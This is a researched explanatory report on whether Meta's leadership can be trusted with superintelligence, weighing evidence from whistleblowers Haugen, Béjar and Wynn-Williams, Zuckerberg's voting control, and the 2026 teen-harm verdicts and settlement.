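# Meta's whistleblowers and whether the company can be trusted with superintelligence

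## Meta's superintelligence plans and the three whistleblowers

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On an average day in December 2025, about 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps. Since 2025 the company has been trying to build superintelligence, AI more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual work. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is chairman and chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes.

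Three former insiders have supplied much of the public evidence on how Zuckerberg and his colleagues weigh safety against growth. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied internal documents and gave them to the press and to regulators in 2021. Arturo Béjar, an engineer who had once run Facebook's safety work, testified to the US Senate in 2023. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy executive, published a memoir in 2025 and then testified too. Critics use this evidence to make the track-record argument, that the public should not trust the same leaders with superintelligence. Meta disputes much of the evidence, and some people who accept it doubt that it has much bearing on AI.

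### What Meta is building

Zuckerberg announced Meta's superintelligence goal on July 30, 2025 in a one-page public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would bring everyone a personal version, an assistant that knows its user deeply, works toward that person's own goals, and sees and hears what the user does through devices such as glasses. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he said, want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. His two sentences on safety promised rigour about "novel safety concerns" and care over what Meta would open source. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) points out that the promise of care over open source was a change of tone, since he had written only a year earlier that open source was necessary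 for a good AI future, and Meta had released its Llama models with open weights, as files that anyone could download, run and alter.

Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit that Meta created in 2025, does this work. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta spent billions of dollars to staff and equip the unit. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, leads it. He joined as part of Meta's investment of about $15 billion in his data-labelling company, Scale AI, according to Capital Brief's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg's superintelligence team*. The larger investment was in computing power. In *Muse Wonder*, an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to write a cheque for "$100 billion, $200 billion" before he had seen the models it would pay for.

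Meta released the first of its Muse models, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents it as the first product of a complete overhaul of the company's AI. Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable model at the time, followed on October 12. Meta built it to act as a personal agent that remembers information about its user between conversations and keeps working on a long task until it finishes. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model as "a major leap toward personal superintelligence", which implies that Meta had not yet reached that goal. In November, Meta introduced a small, cheap model for the routine work that agents repeat all day, described in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). By then Meta was no longer clearly behind its competitors. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, placed the company among the developers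 of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available, and called Zuckerberg an accelerationist, someone who wants AI development to go faster.

Zuckerberg gave his reasons in an August 10, 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that the chief danger of superintelligence is its concentration in a few hands, and that the safe course is to give it to everyone so that people and institutions check one another. He also urged governments not to slow American developers down, writing that even a month's delay to model releases could put the country's lead at risk. Axios, in *Zuckerberg*, quoted him as "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others raise.

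If he is right, safety depends less on the character of any one developer. But the plan still leaves a great deal to Meta's judgement. Zuckerberg wrote in the same essay that any lab that does not let its AI direct substantial computing power toward improving itself will fall behind. He added that all labs should watch such systems carefully and adjust if they see any sign of harmful behaviour. Somebody at Meta would have to notice such a sign and act on it, even though doing so would set the company back in the race. The argument over the record of Meta's leaders is about whether they would do this.

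### One man's votes

At most companies a chief executive with poor judgement answers to the shareholders, but at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. Meta has two classes of shares. Each Class A share, which ordinary investors buy, carries one vote, and each Class B share carries ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), filed before its annual meeting, lists about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares on April 1, 2026. Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of the Class B shares, which gives him about 3.42 billion of the 5.62 billion votes, or 60.8%, from roughly 13.5% of the shares.

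So he would still win if every other shareholder voted against him, even in elections for the directors whose job is to supervise him.

Outside investors have tried to change Meta's voting structure. In 2026, NorthStar Asset Management's pension fund proposed moving to one vote per share over about seven years, and stated that 88% of outside shareholders had backed the idea in 2025. The board replied that the present structure lets managers think long term, and that every director except Zuckerberg is independent. The proposal went to the meeting on May 27, 2026, and Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* reports that the outside investors' proposals lost. Because Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of the votes, the result is almost no evidence of what the other shareholders wanted. Meta does not publish vote totals for each class of share, and its board opposed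 a separate proposal to do so.

Zuckerberg is open about all of this. In the August essay he called Meta "a founder-controlled company" and wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed. He promised the directors a role in approving model releases. He also observed that the chief executives of all frontier labs have extensive authority over releases. That is a fair point, though most of them could not keep their jobs if every other owner voted against them.

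### The three whistleblowers

**Frances Haugen** had worked at Google, Yelp and Pinterest before Facebook, as Meta was then called, recruited her in 2019. She was a product manager on a 200-person team that guarded against election interference, and she left in May 2021. Morris (2021), in *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare*, reports that she left because she had grown alarmed at choices "prioritizing their own profits over public safety". Cadwalladr (2026), in *'We have a $1tn company acting desperate'*, recounts that she photographed thousands of documents one by one and gave them to Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. The newspaper's 2021 series on them became known as the Facebook Files. She also gave thousands of pages to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies. Facebook replied that her testimony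 "just doesn't reflect the company we know".

Copied documents are good evidence of what people inside the company had found, and when, because employees wrote them for colleagues, not for a Senate committee. But a research team's slide does not prove that Zuckerberg read it, and leaders who ignored a warning may have had reasons that nobody wrote down. The research can also be wrong. Haugen chose what to copy, and she told Cadwalladr that probably at least half of it came out within a couple of weeks. She was not drawing a balanced sample of the company's decisions, so the collection cannot show how often leaders took the safer option.

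**Arturo Béjar** was far more senior. From 2009 to 2015 he led Protect & Care, the group responsible for keeping Facebook's users safe, and every six months he reviewed its work with Zuckerberg and the other top executives. He left partly to spend time with his family. Then his daughter began to receive unwanted sexual advances on social media at 14, and in 2019 he returned for two years as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. On October 5, 2021 he emailed Zuckerberg and other leaders about what he had found there. Two years later a government investigation subpoenaed him over those emails. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Béjar (2023) writes that he then realised "nothing had changed".

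Béjar's emails fill one of the gaps in Haugen's documents. They are dated and addressed by name, so they show that a warning went directly to the people in charge. Béjar says that Zuckerberg never replied to his email and that this was unusual, but an unanswered email does not reveal a motive. Béjar's other main exhibit was an internal Instagram survey, known as BEEF (Bad Emotional Experience Feedback), which asked users about harmful experiences in the past seven days. Such a survey can show how many people report a bad experience, including the many who never complain to the company, but not how much lasting harm followed or how much of it a different design would have prevented. The results also depend on how the data are analyzed, and Instagram's researchers later cut one of the figures by nearly half.

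**Sarah Wynn-Williams**, a former New Zealand diplomat and lawyer, talked Facebook into creating a job for her in 2011. She became director of global public policy and worked closely with Zuckerberg and his then second-in-command, Sheryl Sandberg. The company fired Wynn-Williams in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025. On April 9 she testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee, mainly about Facebook's attempts to enter China (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She said that executives had lied about those attempts to employees, shareholders, Congress and the public. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and "false accusations about our executives". It also obtained an arbitrator's order to stop her promoting the book. The order was based on a non-disparagement agreement, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company.

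A witness who was in the room can report what leaders said when nobody was taking notes. Of the three kinds of evidence, only this one comes close to showing motive, but it is also the hardest to check. Wynn-Williams testified under oath and could be prosecuted for a deliberate lie, but the oath doesn't guard against errors in memories that are eight or more years old, or against the resentment a dismissed employee might feel. Some of her testimony relied on internal documents that the senators displayed, which readers can judge for themselves. Other parts concerned things she could not have seen. When senators asked whether Meta's Llama models had helped Chinese developers, she cited press reports, because Meta released those models years after she left.

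None of the three worked at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Haugen and Béjar left Meta in 2021, four years before the lab was created. Their evidence concerns Meta as a social-media company, so applying it to AI requires a further argument.

### The track-record argument

At Wynn-Williams's hearing, Senator Dick Durbin named Haugen and Béjar beside her and said that together they had shown how Meta "consistently chooses profits and growth over people and safety". He was calling for laws on social media. The track-record argument takes the same reading of the evidence and applies it to superintelligence, in four steps:

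1. Meta's leaders knew that their products did serious harm, and they put growth first.
2. They misled outsiders about that harm.
3. The same leaders control Meta's AI, with little to check them.
4. Conduct of this kind carries over to superintelligence.

Step 1 makes two claims, and the second is harder to prove because a company can know about a problem and respond slowly or badly without having chosen growth over fixing it. Evidence that leaders rejected a workable remedy because they would lose users or revenue would settle the matter.

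Step 2 matters because much of what outsiders know about Meta's models will come from Meta. When the company released Muse Spark, it reported that the model fell within safe margins on every frontier risk it had measured. Apollo Research, an outside group, had tested a version shortly before launch, but Meta made the overall judgment itself. Regulators can respond to a careless developer's problems if it reports them candidly, but if it misleads them, they may not find out until the harm is done.

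Step 3 is largely a matter of public record, though "the same leaders" is somewhat too broad. Of the executives Béjar named in his six-monthly reviews, Zuckerberg and Chris Cox were still among Meta's top officers in 2026. Sandberg had left, and Wang arrived only in 2025. The step depends mostly on Zuckerberg, whose 60.8% of the voting power makes it strong.

Step 4 is a prediction, so no document from 2021 can prove it. It is more plausible if Meta's past conduct came from something lasting, such as Zuckerberg's priorities or his freedom from outside control, than if it came from something specific to social media, such as a business that earns more the longer people scroll.

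Step 4 matters more than step 2, because without it the argument supports no conclusion about AI. Without step 2, there is still a weaker argument about leaders who were honest but had the wrong priorities.

People who have considered the argument hold one of three positions. Some think Meta's record is a good reason not to trust its leaders with superintelligence. Others, including Meta, say that critics have misread the evidence or that parts of it are false. A third group accepts the evidence but doubts that it predicts how Meta will act with AI, or that it shows Meta to be worse than its rivals. But if OpenAI or Google would behave no better, that is a reason to worry about them too, and it doesn't make Meta more trustworthy.

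## Did Meta's leaders know of harm to teenagers and put growth first?

The most widely quoted of Haugen's documents are slides about Instagram and teenage girls. *The Wall Street Journal* published their main findings in September 2021 as part of the Facebook Files. Much of the later argument about what Meta knew is based on a few percentages from those slides, and people often misstate whom they describe.

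### What Instagram's researchers found

The best-known figures come from two internal studies from 2019. In one, researchers held long conversations with 40 teenagers and surveyed about 2,500 in the United States and Britain. In the other, they surveyed Instagram users in several countries about twelve common problems, including loneliness, anxiety and body image. People who had a given problem said whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or had no effect.

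The claim that Instagram makes body image worse for one in three teenage girls comes from the second survey. The figure was 32% of only those girls who already felt bad about their bodies. If, hypothetically, 40% of girls on Instagram felt that way, the finding would apply to about 13% of all girls on Instagram.

The figures on suicidal thoughts came from the first study and rest on even fewer answers. Among teenagers who reported such thoughts, 13% of the British and 6% of the Americans traced them to Instagram. Meta replied that this was about 1% of everyone who took the survey, or roughly 25 people. An estimate from so few answers deserves little weight, but 1% of ten million teenagers would be 100,000.

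Meta also published both sets of slides with annotations, in which it argued that some headings overstated the results and that the research could not show causation. Its head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, wrote that on 11 of the 12 problems, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Body image was the exception, though most of the girls still said Instagram helped or made no difference. This is a fair correction to the headlines, but a product that helps most of its users can still seriously harm a minority, and the slides were about that risk.

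Some independent researchers doubted that the surveys showed harm at all. Laurence Steinberg, a psychologist at Temple University, argued in *The New York Times* in October 2021 that nobody yet knew whether Instagram harms girls, because people are poor judges of what causes their moods and unhappy girls may spend more time on Instagram. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to the 11 problems that girls said Instagram helped with.

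The track-record argument depends more on what Meta did with the researchers' results than on whether the researchers were right. Haugen told a Senate subcommittee on October 5, 2021, that Meta's leaders knew how to make Instagram safer but would not do it because they put profits first. During the hearing, a company spokesman pointed out that she had never worked on child safety or on Instagram. That weakens her account of the leaders' motives, but not the evidence in the documents. Zuckerberg replied in a Facebook post that it was "just not true" that the company put profit over safety.

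### Béjar's survey and his email

Béjar, who had worked on Instagram, sent his email to Zuckerberg on the day Haugen testified. Much of the email relied on the BEEF survey of about 238,000 users. Steinberg's objection has less force against this survey, because a girl usually knows whether somebody made a sexual advance to her that week, even though she may not know why she is sad.

The first analysis covered users aged 13 to 15. Béjar told the Senate in 2023 that 21.8% of them said they had been bullied in the past week, 39.4% had compared themselves unfavourably with others, and 24.4% had received unwanted sexual advances. Instagram's researchers later revised the last figure to 13%, which is still about one young teenager in eight in a single week. Béjar reported the correction but did not give the reason for it. A cut that large is a reason for some caution about the other two figures,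 which came from the same early analysis.

He also told Zuckerberg that 51% of Instagram users had a bad experience each week, that only 1% of them reported it, and that 2% of those reports got the material taken down. That is about 10 removals for every 51,000 users who had a bad experience.

Sandberg wrote back with sympathy for Béjar's daughter but proposed nothing. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, asked for a meeting. Zuckerberg did not answer. Almost two years later, in September 2023, Béjar still could not find a way for a minor to flag a conversation as an unwanted sexual advance. He described the leaders' response as "essentially nothing", although he had left Meta by then and could not see what its staff were working on.

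The replies settle most of the question about knowledge, since they show that Sandberg and Mosseri had read the warning.

### Why Meta's published figures were so much lower

When critics cite figures like these, Meta usually responds with prevalence, the share of content views that are of material that breaks its rules. Prevalence is typically a small fraction of 1%. That figure can be accurate even when a large share of teenagers report harm in a survey, because it is a share of views rather than of people.

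The share of teenagers who see material that breaks the rules can be much larger than the share of views that contain it. As an invented example, suppose that 0.05% of views, or one in 2,000, are of such material, and that each teenager sees 2,000 items a week. If all teenagers run the same risk, the chance of seeing none of it in a week is 0.9995 to the power of 2,000, or about 37%, so about 63% of teenagers would see at least one item that breaks the rules. If half of the teenagers saw all of the bad material, the share of all teenagers who saw any would be about 43%, still hundreds of times larger than 0.05%.

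Prevalence can also miss some harms entirely. A measure of posts and videos may leave out private messages, where a stranger can approach a teenager unseen. Much of what upsets teenagers breaks no rule. Béjar wrote that when he ran Facebook's safety work, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not violate company policy. In half of the cases teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider.

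Those last two facts support Meta's case as well as its critics', since removing content that breaks the rules can't solve a problem made up largely of permitted content. Béjar tried to help the teenager directly. His team built a series of questions about what was happening and how the user felt, and as it improved the questions, the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished them rose from 11% to 82%. When he came back in 2019, the tools for bullied teenagers were gone, and nobody on the Instagram team knew about the earlier work.

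Prevalence is a reasonable measure of how well Meta keeps banned material out of sight. But Meta misled people if it quoted prevalence to show how many teenagers have bad experiences, and it had a survey that measured this much more closely.

### Did growth come first?

The most direct evidence that Meta's leaders chose growth over safety is in court filings, where the company's opponents selected the quotations.

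The states that sued Meta wrote in their 2023 complaint that in 2020 Zuckerberg personally blocked a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, after his staff had argued for one. By their account, he said that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. This is unusually good evidence about who made the decision, but his motive is less clear, because asking for data before banning something popular can be honest caution. Béjar thinks the demand for data was part of the trouble, and wrote that for Meta "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist".

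The second example concerns private accounts, which make it harder for strangers to reach teenagers. In a brief made public in November 2025, plaintiffs in related lawsuits alleged that Instagram's researchers recommended in 2019 that all teenagers' accounts be private by default. The following year, according to the brief, Meta's growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made the change. Instagram made private accounts the default for new users under 16 in 2021 and extended the setting to teenagers generally in 2024. Meta said the plaintiffs had relied on cherry-picked quotations.

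If the brief is accurate, Meta had a workable remedy, estimated how many users it would lose by adopting it, and took years to adopt it in full. That comes close to proving the charge, but the evidence doesn't show that Zuckerberg made the decision or that the estimate caused the delay.

Béjar's evidence about Meta's motive is mixed. In 2023 he wrote that he didn't expect his proposed reforms to affect Meta's revenue or profits significantly. If he was right, neglect explains Meta's failure to adopt them better than fear of losing money does. By August 2026 he was more definite. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that he told the court in the states' case in Oakland, California, that the company had chosen users and revenue over safety at almost every turn. He blamed a culture that Zuckerberg had created and that only Zuckerberg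 could have changed.

Under cross-examination by Meta's lawyer, Béjar said that his former teams were full of qualified people he respected, and that none of the risks he worked on had been solved. This helps Meta's case a little, because a problem that able people failed to solve may simply be hard. But that difficulty does not explain why the company would turn down or delay the partial remedies they proposed.

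### The verdicts of 2026

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. One heard New Mexico's claim that the company had deceived the public about dangers to children, including sexual exploitation. That jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). To impose those penalties, the jury had to find that the violations were wilful, not just careless.

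Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's separate claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a continuing danger that a court can order a company to reduce. The trial took place in May, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), and he ruled for the state in August. Tech Policy Press quotes him calling Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis in the state. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. He also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, along with warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots, but PBS (2026) reports that he set no deadline for introducing them. Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the judge's ruling.

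The Los Angeles case concerned one young woman, Kaley, who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury found Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, negligent in designing their platforms and failing to warn users. Fortune (2026) reports an award of $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages, which California law allows only for malice, oppression or fraud. Meta's share was $4.2 million, according to Reuters' *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict* (2026). The trial judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta appealed in July.

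These findings count for more than a complaint or a whistleblower's opinion because Meta had the chance to answer the evidence, though they could still be overturned on appeal. The defendant in both cases was Meta, not Zuckerberg, so neither jury had to decide which of its leaders had put growth first. The New Mexico verdict mainly supports the second step of the track-record argument, that Meta misled outsiders. The Los Angeles verdict is about what happened to one person, so it doesn't show how common such harm is.

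### The Oakland settlement

The Oakland trial produced no finding on the main allegations by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, that Meta designed its apps to hook children and lied about the risks. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that there were real factual disputes over deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), she decided one point against the company, ruling that if the federal children's privacy law applied, Meta had not met its requirements for notifying parents and getting their consent.

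Jurors heard evidence for about a week. One exhibit, a 2023 slide deck on how Meta deals with regulation, included the line "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Its co-author, an Instagram design director, said he did not remember writing it, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Mosseri began testifying on August 25 and denied hiding safety information from the public. The two sides settled the next morning, before Zuckerberg could be called.

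News reports put the maximum payment between $16.7 billion and $18 billion, mostly because some figures leave out Texas, which signed a separate agreement. The multistate group will receive between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, and Texas will receive more than $1 billion in addition, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. Meta (2026) gives a combined total of about $18 billion over ten years. The $16.7 billion figure and the $17.2 billion that PPC Land (2026) takes from the court exhibits are slightly different counts of the multistate part. Not all of the money concerns teenagers. MLex (2026) reports that, according to Connecticut's attorney general, the total includes a payment over Cambridge Analytica, a privacy scandal that broke in 2018.

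Only about $12.7 billion of Meta's $18 billion settlement is certain. The company will owe the other $5.3 billion if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pays a matching amount. Half of that sum depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also lists Snap among the rivals that must accept similar obligations. None of these rivals was a party to the case, and the judge questioned how likely the payments were. The parties answered that states were suing the rivals too, or were seeking laws that would bind them.

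Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on August 26, the day she received it. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. The terms prevent anyone from using the deal as an admission in other cases. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement, and lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

Meta's large settlement is not necessarily a confession, because the company had other reasons to sign. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) that Meta faced more damaging documents and Zuckerberg's testimony if the trial went on. She would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more about what Meta knew and when. The article puts the settlement's cost at about three months of Meta's profit.

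### Do Meta's safety measures work?

Meta's best answer to the charge of indifference is what it has built since 2021, especially Teen Accounts, which it launched in 2024. These give teenagers private accounts, limits on who can message them and stricter content settings by default. That addresses one of Béjar's main complaints, that Meta makes safety features optional. In Oakland he compared Instagram's "quiet mode", which mutes notifications if a user turns it on, to an air bag that a driver has to switch on before every trip.

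In September 2025, Béjar and researchers at Northeastern University and New York University published the results of testing 47 of Instagram's teen safety features with test accounts. They judged 30 of them ineffective or no longer available, and found only eight that worked without serious limitations. Meta said that the report misrepresented its work, and that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Béjar was hardly neutral, but other people can repeat the tests. Meta's claim is about the effects on teenagers, which matter more than whether each feature works, but it relies on the company's own measurements.

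In Oakland, the states accused Mosseri of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close the app, even though very few of them used it, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. The trial ended before the jury could decide whether this was deceptive.

The settlement makes several protections for teenagers harder to avoid. They get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. They need a parent's permission to lift either restriction. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers and answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours. The judgment also forbids false or misleading claims about safety features.

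However, direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night-time block, so these rules will do little about unwanted advances. Meta has separately promised to make it harder for suspicious adults to find and contact teenagers. Teenagers will get the feed without personal recommendations only if they or a parent choose it, and few people change their settings. Béjar told Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm", and that two hours a day of something harmful is still harmful.

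An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years, with access to raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are not binding. Meta has also agreed to keep measuring how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences. In 2023, Béjar asked for companies to publish such figures every quarter, starting with how many teenagers had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past seven days. But parents are unlikely to see Meta's data. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

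## How reliable is Sarah Wynn-Williams's account?

The New Mexico jury found that Meta had deceived the public about dangers to children. Sarah Wynn-Williams accuses Meta's leaders of lying to Congress about China. If she is right, they misled the people whose job was to oversee them. Her evidence is uneven, and some of what she told senators about AI is wrong.

Wynn-Williams's memoir, *Careless People*, describes Zuckerberg's long effort to get Facebook back into China, which had blocked it in 2009. She also accuses senior executives of sexual harassment, and says the company offered advertisers access to teenagers at moments when they felt worthless. Jennifer Szalai, who reviewed the book for *The New York Times*, found it "darkly funny and genuinely shocking", but a reviewer can't check what people said in a closed meeting. According to the NZ Herald, the publisher said the book had gone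 through "a thorough editing and vetting process". Meta said Wynn-Williams had avoided the industry's usual fact-checking. *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a Meta statement calling the book "divorced from reality, disparaging and riddled with false claims".

Former colleagues' accounts, which both sides relayed secondhand, don't settle the matter. Wynn-Williams told the Senate that people had contacted her to say they remembered being in the meetings. Heidi Swartz, Meta's employment lawyer, wrote in May 2025 that many current and former employees had raised concerns about Wynn-Williams's behaviour.

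### The China documents

Wynn-Williams's best-supported claim is that Facebook built censorship tools for Beijing. In an internal chat shown at the April 2025 hearing (in the transcript from Lima-Strong), Facebook staff planned a "phase zero" in which they would identify the traffic China was already blocking and Facebook would block it itself. One called this a "good way to build trust". *The New York Times* had also reported in 2016 that Facebook had developed software to suppress posts in particular places, so this part of the story does not depend on her account.

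Wynn-Williams also said that Chinese officials tested Facebook's censorship tools and asked for changes, and that any post with more than 10,000 views went to a reviewer called the "chief editor", who could also switch off the whole service in a region such as Xinjiang. She was less consistent about where Facebook used the system. She first said that the view counters had been "not just installed but activated" in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but a few minutes later she said that Facebook had planned to cover those places. Running the counters on real people's posts would be much worse than planning to do so.

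The senators displayed an email about the terms of Facebook's entry into China, which said "Facebook will agree to grant the Chinese government access to Chinese user data". The offer included users in Hong Kong. This is strong evidence of what Facebook was willing to concede, but nothing in the exhibits shows that it ever handed over the data.

Her claim about Americans' data is weaker. In her opening statement she said executives had decided to give the Chinese Communist Party access to it, but under questioning she described only a risk. Facebook had considered putting servers in China to speed up the service, and those servers would have held Americans' messages to Chinese users. Asked whether the government could have reached that data, she answered "potentially, yes". She also said a security engineer had written that the plan crossed the engineer's own red line but not Zuckerberg's.

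Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), the lawsuit she filed against Meta in June, quotes another internal document on the risks of the China plan. One risk was that employees would answer requests for user data in ways that "could lead to death, torture and incarceration". Another was that staff might leak details to highlight "differences in what we say to the public vs what we do". Her lawyers chose the extracts, but it is hard to imagine an innocent context for the second.

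Meta replied in 2025 that its interest in China had been public for years and that it does not operate its services there. That answers the suggestion of a secret ambition but does not address the documents.

Wynn-Williams called Meta's reply a lie because the company has an $18 billion business in China. Her figure matches Meta's accounts for 2024, which show about $18.4 billion in revenue from China, or 11% of the total. But most of that comes from Chinese companies that pay to advertise to people in other countries, and Meta can sell those ads even though its apps are blocked in China. Her better example was Oculus, Meta's virtual-reality business, which she said had launched in China in 2014 with "a strategy of playing dumb". If so, Meta's denial was too broad.

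### What Meta told Congress

Wynn-Williams and the senators concentrated on two statements. The first concerned Guo Wengui, a Chinese critic of his country's government who lived in the United States. Facebook took down his profile in April 2017 and made the ban permanent that September. Senator Marco Rubio asked Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, whether the Chinese government had applied any pressure to block the account. Stretch said it had not and that Facebook had handled the matter through its regular procedures.

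Notes of a meeting with a Chinese official contradict what Stretch told Congress. The official wanted Facebook to deal with Guo's page, and according to the notes, Facebook should use such situations to show it could "address mutual interests". So there was pressure, and Stretch's answer was false. Wynn-Williams agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that it was "an outright lie", but the notes don't establish that, because they don't show that Stretch had seen them. They also don't show that Facebook would have left the page up if nobody had asked.

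The other statement was Zuckerberg's answer to Senator Patrick Leahy, who asked him in 2018 whether Facebook would comply with Chinese censorship and whether it had built tools to do so. Zuckerberg answered that because China had blocked Facebook since 2009, the company was "not in a position to know exactly" how the government would apply its laws. The word "exactly" may make this literally true, but the answer was misleading. According to Wynn-Williams, Facebook had by then spent about four years talking to Chinese officials and had discussed specific terms.

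This answer to the Senate is her best evidence that Zuckerberg himself misled outsiders. Lawyers may well have drafted it, but it was sent in his name. She testified that he led the China project more closely than any other she worked on, and that it was "unthinkable" that he did not know the risks. She also said that the board's lead independent director had been on the China project's payroll. That would be a serious failure of oversight, but neither she nor the senators produced a document at the hearing to support the claim.

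### The AI briefings and Llama

Wynn-Williams told the senators that from 2015 Facebook briefed the Chinese Communist Party on AI and other technologies to help China outcompete American companies. She said one could draw "a straight line" from those briefings to the Chinese military's use of Meta's Llama models.

There is some reason to believe the first half. She described documents in which Facebook told China it could help the country rely less on Cisco and IBM, and she offered to provide them. But she became vague when senators asked about AI. Senator Chuck Grassley asked what technology Facebook had provided, and Hawley asked whether the AI briefings were regular. She told each of them that it was a great area for the committee to investigate.

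The evidence does not support the second half. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, more than five years after Facebook fired her. Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the design behind Llama and most other language models, until June 2017, so the early briefings could not have covered that either. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for intelligence work. Meta said this broke its terms of use. Anyone could download the model, so the researchers would not have needed a briefing from 2015.

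Wynn-Williams's written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), list networking equipment for data centres, servers with graphics chips, storage and rack designs among the subjects of the briefings. Facebook had been publishing designs of this sort since 2011 through its Open Compute Project, which she said had five Chinese member companies. Explanations from Facebook's engineers might still have saved Chinese engineers some time. She also lists demonstrations of facial recognition. A police state could use that technology without any help from Llama, so this is a reasonable but separate objection to the briefings.

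Wynn-Williams makes a plainer mistake in her written answers, where she says that China's DeepSeek and Qwen 3 models "are built on" Llama and would not have been possible without it. Her source, an Amazon post on running "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models", describes the reverse. DeepSeek had improved copies of Llama by training them on the output of its own R1 model, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek did borrow from Llama's design for its first language model, but it relied on Llama much less than she told the Senate.

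This suggests that she is a much better witness to what she saw at Facebook than to what happened in AI afterwards, and that she tends to state the strongest version of a claim. It doesn't make the documents from 2014 to 2017 less authentic.

### Advertising to unhappy teenagers

A confidential Facebook document leaked from Australia in April 2017. In it, the company told advertisers that it could detect when teenagers felt "worthless", "insecure" or "like a failure". Facebook first promised to investigate the "process failure", then said it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state.

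Wynn-Williams says that this denial was a lie. In her most disturbing example, she says that when a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, Facebook treated this as a signal for advertisers to show her beauty products. The senators displayed an internal chat in which a policy director asked whether Facebook was really researching young mothers and their emotional state. A colleague had seen the topic on a list, and someone in the chat acknowledged "a level of behavioral targeting". The chat shows that the research interest went beyond one rogue document in Australia, but not that anyone sold advertising based on a deleted selfie.

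In her written answers, Wynn-Williams also cites a patent application on inferring personality and a 2016 marketing guide to emotions, but neither proves that Facebook used such a system on teenagers. She says in her lawsuit that she first learned of the practice from the leak. She then asked for an independent audit, and executives told her that lawyers discouraged the word "audit". If that is accurate, Facebook issued a flat denial while avoiding the inquiry that could have confirmed it.

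### The conduct of executives

The harassment allegations mainly concern Joel Kaplan, her manager, who became Meta's head of global affairs in 2025. In emails that Grassley published, Kaplan asked her "Who is your sugar daddy?" after approving a new post for her team, and made a crude sexual joke about her citizenship test. She also alleges that he ground against her on a dance floor at a work event. A colleague confirmed hearing him call her "sultry" that evening but did not confirm the physical contact. Only her own testimony supports her claim that Sandberg repeatedly told her to "come to bed" on a private flight.

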